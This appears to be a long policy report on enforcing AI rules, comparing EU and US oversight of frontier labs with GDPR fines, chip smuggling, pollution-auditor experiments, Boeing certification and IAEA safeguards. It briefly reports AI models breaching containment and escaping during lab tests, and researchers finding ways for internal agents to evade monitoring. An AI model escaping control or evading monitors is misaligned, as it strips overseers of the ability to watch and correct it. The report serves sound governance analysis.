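The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Most of the companies seem to have faced questions about copyright and training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on Euractiv, describes a separate set of requests to selected developers of the most advanced models.

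Those developers had to explain how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they protect their buildings and equipment, and how they monitor a model after release. The AI Office also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' advice. The last question is worth asking because a company can easily commission a critical review and then ignore it.

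The inquiry then narrowed to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's independent scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) says that the companies had to disclose every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

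Officials may still lose an argument about whether the law applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The lawyer Barry Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, before the intruders got into Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch offers the Commission the narrower argument that the report on it therefore had to cover the unreleased model as well.

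The Commission's November account mentions no finding or fine. That isn't surprising after three months, and a careful regulator would want the facts before accusing anyone. Still, the AI Office was asking for a full list of escapes months after the best-known one, while the companies kept developing new models. American officials have moved at a similar pace under general consumer law. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios reporting that Bot Mutiny cites.

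### Large fines, slow payment

Enforcement of the EU's data-protection law suggests that a regulator can impose large fines on technology companies but collect little of the money. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with the AI Act's 3% for providers of general-purpose models. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases. According to Irish press reports in early 2026, it had imposed roughly €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

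Most of the unpaid fines were tied up in appeals. The Irish regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or the company has lost its appeal, so the unpaid sum reflects delay more than failure to enforce. Reaching a decision can also take years. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States in 2013, and the resulting €1.2 billion fine came in 2023. His organisation filed another complaint, about how Facebook obtained consent, on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decision took more than four and a half years. In that case, the Irish regulator had proposed fining Facebook at most €36 million, and raised this to €210 million only after the EU's data-protection authorities jointly issued a binding decision.

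Delay makes a fine cheaper. For a company that expects a 10% annual return on its money, a fine due in five years costs about 62% of its face value today. A fast-growing AI company might expect a much higher return, which would lower the cost further.

Orders to stop have worked faster. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court to prevent X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. The AI Act avoids one of the GDPR's problems because the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, without waiting for one member state to act. Companies can still challenge the Commission's fines in the EU courts.

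### Chips that cross borders

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American controls on the export of advanced AI chips to China. It knows what Nvidia makes but often loses track of the chips after a few resales. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region through which smugglers often sent chips.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that it accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. By then, officials had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

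At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the median estimate implies a trade worth $3.5 billion a year, and the whole case would make up less than 5% of it. The low estimate implies a trade worth $250 million a year, and the case would make up nearly two-thirds. Nobody can confidently estimate Becker's p, the probability that an offence leads to conviction, when the number of undetected offences is so uncertain.

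Political priorities can also change while officials are enforcing a rule. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips, one of the two types in the case, to approved customers in China. Such announcements may give smugglers reason to doubt that a ban will last.

A regulator knows where to find a frontier AI company but has difficulty learning what happens inside it, and more officers at ports would not help with that.

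### Do more inspections help?

The obvious response to weak detection is to inspect more often. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They randomly chose half of the 960 industrial plants in their sample to receive extra inspections, which roughly doubled the inspection rate. The regulator had to spread the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit.

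The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others. Inspectors found more violations, but most were moderate. The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, so a plant just over the limit could expect little more than another visit.

Under the ordinary system, inspectors had concentrated on the plants they suspected. In a model of these choices estimated from the experiment, half of the plants would receive less than one inspection a year, while those that looked dirtiest might receive ten. Inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The inspectors evidently had useful local knowledge that went unused under a rule that treated every plant alike.

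An AI regulator has far fewer companies to choose from, so its discretion would mostly concern which models, training runs and incidents to examine. The Gujarat result and Fukuyama's argument about capacity and autonomy both favour letting experienced staff decide. But new staff may not yet know enough to choose well, and a captured agency could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting companies it favours. A regulator could guard against both problems by choosing a small share of inspections at random and comparing their results with those of the targeted ones.

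## Can private auditors do the state's checking?

A government that cannot hire enough inspectors could require AI companies to pay private ones, and do the smaller job of checking those inspectors. Financial auditing already works roughly this way in the United States. Listed companies hire accounting firms to audit their books, and a board that Congress created in 2002 inspects those firms.

### Regulatory markets

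*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out an ambitious version of this idea for AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would cover. In their model, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on price and efficiency. The government audits their results and can revoke their licences, which should prevent them from competing by being lenient.

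Hadfield and Clark leave the choice of goals to the government because they consider that choice political. They object to relying on industry standards bodies for the same reason. One international standard for managing AI, for example, requires a business to assess its effects on human rights but lets the business set its own objectives.

The model works best where officials can count the results, as they can with car accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first regulator would have a 90% chance of a spotless record, against 99% for the second. For the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose a licensing panel of experts who would judge whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence".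 That is sensible, but the panel would need much of the expertise of a public testing centre.

Hadfield and Clark also expect a government to save effort by supervising perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. They accept that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain with only two or three clients, and an auditor with so few clients can't easily afford to lose one. Their model seems better suited to the thousands of banks and employers that use AI.

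### Auditors in the federal draft and in Illinois

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's House draft, the Great American AI Act, borrows part of this model. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, says CAISI would license "independent verification organizations". Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one and give it sufficient access to company materials. The auditors would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. They would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the federal attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had opted in. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

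Transformer points out that the draft would not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. It would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This protection might be necessary to attract any auditors, since a single catastrophe could cost an auditor far more than it would ever earn in fees. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded those agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Auditors with the same immunity would need close supervision from CAISI.

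In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also requires independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor as of 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report.

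The Illinois audit has a narrower purpose than the federal draft's. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The federal draft's second question, whether the framework is good enough, is more useful but much harder to answer.

### Pay, speed and specialisation

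The best argument for private auditors is that they can hire people the government can't. An auditing company can match the half-million-dollar salaries AI companies pay, and developers bear the cost. The company can also buy computers without waiting for an appropriation. Trahan's office argues in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

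Several auditors can also specialise, with one testing whether an AI system helps people build biological weapons and another testing whether it helps them hack. A single agency may keep using a poor method for years, whereas investors can back several methods at once. Hadfield and Clark add that an auditor could hold licences in many countries. A state with few AI specialists could then accept an auditor that richer countries had already examined, and still keep the right to refuse.

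Private auditors may also be harder for a president to control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so neutral technical work needs to be done outside them. CAISI's changes of director in the spring and summer of 2026 make that argument more persuasive. But a president who controls the licensing agency could pressure the auditors.

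### The Gujarat auditor experiment

All these advantages depend on auditors telling the truth about the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, alongside their experiment on extra inspections. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

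In practice most of the reports were of little use. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for particles fell just below the limit.

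The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
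- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

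Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

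Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. The regulator also had a record of punishing polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants, so plants had a lot to lose if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

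AI audits share the feature that did much of the harm in Gujarat, because the company chooses and pays its auditor.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | Recertification; little review of reports |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | Central fund, at a fixed rate | Repeat measurements; bonuses for accuracy |
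| Illinois, from 2028 | The AI company | The AI company | Rules on competence, conflicts of interest and publication |
| Draft federal act | The AI company, from licensed auditors | The AI company | CAISI can revoke the licence |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry fees | Accreditation and government oversight |

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse, a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This proposal comes closest to the system that worked. However, companies would choose whether to pay the fees, so those with the most to hide might stay out.

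The Gujarat result may not carry over fully even to a compulsory scheme. Engineers measuring smoke from the same chimney can use the same instrument, but AI testers may disagree because they used different prompts or amounts of compute. Officials could then struggle to tell a dishonest auditor from an unlucky one. Randomly assigning auditors also helps less when only three or four organisations are competent to do the work.

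### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has relied on delegation for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers certify parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 people who did this work, and a few dozen FAA officials supervised them. This arrangement is more extreme than hiring an outside auditor. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

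The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

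The House Transportation Committee's final report in 2020 blamed both Boeing and the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of employees in that role reported potential undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had too few engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge the work it had delegated. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

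Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Companies must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Congress had good reasons to keep the system. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself. American regulators have also used private representatives since the 1920s, and flying became very safe during that time. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, until a collision with an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. Pilot training and accident investigation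 also contributed to this record, so it does not prove that delegation is harmless, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation must fail.

The FAA took back the final checks on each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it returned some of them to Boeing, with company staff and federal inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA could change how much it delegated only because it still employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft.

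### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

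OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. OpenAI made agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has less reason to please a client than Gujarat's auditors had. It is less clear who pays for the other assessors' work. Goodfire, a for-profit company, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI has a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors.

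METR's reports have been critical. On 20 October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's own analysis "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later METR reported that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had found ways for OpenAI's internal agents to avoid monitoring. When their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

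Redactions can still hide important evidence. Examples missing from the public version of its review led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check that judgment themselves.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, are public officials with a legal right to be there, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. The White House Accord's promise of outside evaluators is not enforceable either.

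### What the state has to keep

Private auditors can help with the first two steps of enforcement, noticing a breach and understanding the evidence. They cannot decide how much risk the public should accept, and they should not decide who is fit to be an auditor. The federal draft would give both decisions to CAISI, which would need staff who could recognise when an auditor had submitted a weak test.

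The state also has to repeat some of the auditors' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This need not take a large agency. If ten developers each had two audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean four a year, which a well-equipped centre of 30 people might manage. The centre's staff would need the same access to the models as the auditors, and neither the developer nor the auditor should know in advance which audits the centre will repeat.

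Only the state can compel a company to act on what an auditor finds, and the FAA's response to the first MAX crash shows that the state can do too little even when it does the analysis itself. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

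## How does the international control of nuclear material work?

A national regulator can fine a company or take it to court, but no comparable authority has power over governments. States that want to limit nuclear weapons therefore depend on verification, in which one party uses its own evidence to check whether another is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out most of this verification. Its safeguards, which succeeded a far more ambitious scheme, are designed to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses.

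### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised the State Department that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building them. The group's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any government caught enriching uranium would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it gave. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a large lead if the arrangement collapsed.

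Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version that June. He told the delegates that the choice was "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams (2005)). According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), he changed the plan to require "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would now begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

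Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. The Americans would have had to disarm before they could be sure nobody else was building a bomb. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

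The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse Baruch's proposal. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, observed that its only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. Inspectors would also learn where the Soviet plants were, which could help the Americans bomb them. And the Soviets expected the United States to control any international authority in practice.

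Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. The most general was a conflict between transparency and security, because Soviet leaders would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials as a mortal threat. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little need to trade it away, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

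A fairer sequence of steps might have removed some Soviet objections, but historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a frightening technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, although much of the support for this one was shallow or cynical. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to treat the episode as a cautionary tale, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

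### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes it as an exchange in which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology and other countries would forgo nuclear weapons. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that they stayed peaceful. Unlike the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, the IAEA does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors.

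The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned the exchange into law. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. They promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

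The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal. According to the IAEA, safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states cover only "selected facilities". The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

### How safeguards work

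A state without nuclear weapons starts by declaring all its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors use the designs to work out where material enters, moves and leaves, and where someone could remove it.

Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, much as a bank does with cash. They measure what arrives, what leaves and what remains at the end of each period. The difference between the amount recorded in the accounts and the amount they find is called "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal because no measurement is perfect.

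Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If a container's seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody has opened it, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

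During an inspection, officials compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, and take samples for laboratories to analyse. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks they have to look for, such as an operator falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the visit.

The agency's staff report their findings to its 35-nation Board of Governors. If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. However, each of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto sanctions.

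### How much missing material matters

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that these amounts are not the minimum for a weapon, although people often describe them that way. They allow for losses in manufacturing, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

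How quickly inspectors must notice a loss depends on the form of the material. The glossary's estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
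| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Accounts alone cannot always detect such a loss. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 100 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 120 kg left, but the operators find 115 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. Suppose also that the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1% of the year's throughput, or 8 kg, which is about the accuracy the IAEA has long expected of such plants. Measurement error alone would then produce a surplus or shortfall of at least 5 kg in about half of all years.

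Inspectors might investigate any shortfall above 13 kg, so that a plant with no theft would cause a false alarm only one year in twenty. A theft of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would then trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if about 26 kg were stolen.

The problem is worse at larger plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the same 1% error is 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a theft from the accounts only once it reached about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

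Balancing the plant's material accounts every month would help, because the error for one month's throughput would be only about 7 kg. But someone could still take an amount smaller than the error each month without being detected, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Few countries have such plants. Ordinary power reactors use fuel in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

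### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors who checked its declared material in the 1980s reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They found a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place in buildings off the inspectors' route at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly.

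Most of this programme involved material and buildings that Iraq had never declared, so better accounting would not have exposed it. In 1993 the IAEA began to look for ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, some of its research, and its production of equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them wipe surfaces there for microscopic particles that reveal undeclared enrichment.

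When the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity in such a state, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63, according to an EU statement to the agency's board. The assurance is weaker everywhere else. For 15 of the 190 states with safeguards in 2024, the agency could not draw a full conclusion even about declared material, because those states still followed old rules for countries with little nuclear material (IAEA, 2025).

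### North Korea

In North Korea, the inspectors noticed the deception. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis suggested it had done so several times. The IAEA therefore asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty.

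North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first binding sanctions only after that test, 13 years after the inspectors had raised the alarm. China, North Korea's main ally, had resisted strong measures, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The IAEA still maintains "enhanced readiness" to return, according to its *Safeguards in 2025*.

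### Iran

Iranian dissidents revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran voluntarily followed the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006. It did so again from 2016 under a deal with six world powers, which limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran then began exceeding the deal's limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, so the agency could no longer look for undeclared sites.

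On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the board passed another resolution about its programme. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in February 2026.

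The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. This uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. They now can't say how much there is or where it is, although the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

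Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began, and they do not know its exact location.

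Iran refuses to discuss inspections while Trump is threatening further attacks, but says it will resume them when conditions permit, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. The United States and three European governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", and the UN nuclear agency has found no technical reason to keep inspectors out. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said deputies were ready to urgently pass a law to leave the treaty (NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026)).

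The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, which inspections could not have done. But they also ended routine checks on uranium that could supply about ten bombs. Iran says it fears that inspectors might help an enemy choose its targets, a fear similar to the Soviet Union's in 1946. A government with something to hide would also have reason to make that argument, and Iran was obstructing the agency years before the bombing.

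### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. Researchers disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors have helped keep the number low.

American protection explains why many of the countries that Kennedy had in mind did not build the bomb. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they faced serious threats and no great power had promised to defend them. South Korea began working towards a weapon in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976, when the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. American allies thus had less need for a bomb and risked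 losing American protection if they built one. But Britain and France built theirs while allied with the United States, and Sweden gave up its weapons research without a formal alliance.

Export controls can slow a determined state's work on nuclear weapons more reliably than they can stop it. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear exports. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later evaded such rules and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never got its centrifuges working on a large scale and gave up its weapons program in 2003, after American and European officials intercepted a shipment of parts. North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

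Cost is a weaker explanation for the bomb's limited spread, because Pakistan and North Korea are poor and have built one, while Germany and Japan could easily afford it. The ability to run a large scientific project may matter more than money. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that started a dedicated weapons programme before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames rulers who interfered with their scientists, so low state capacity may have limited the spread of the bomb. But the later programmes also faced export controls and inspections, so it is difficult to separate the causes.

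Norms are the hardest influence to measure. Swedish public opinion turned against building a bomb in the 1960s, but the military also came to doubt that it was worth the money. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, when its leaders wanted to end the country's isolation and the Soviet threat was disappearing. A growing belief that respectable countries do without the bomb could explain both decisions, but so could more practical motives.

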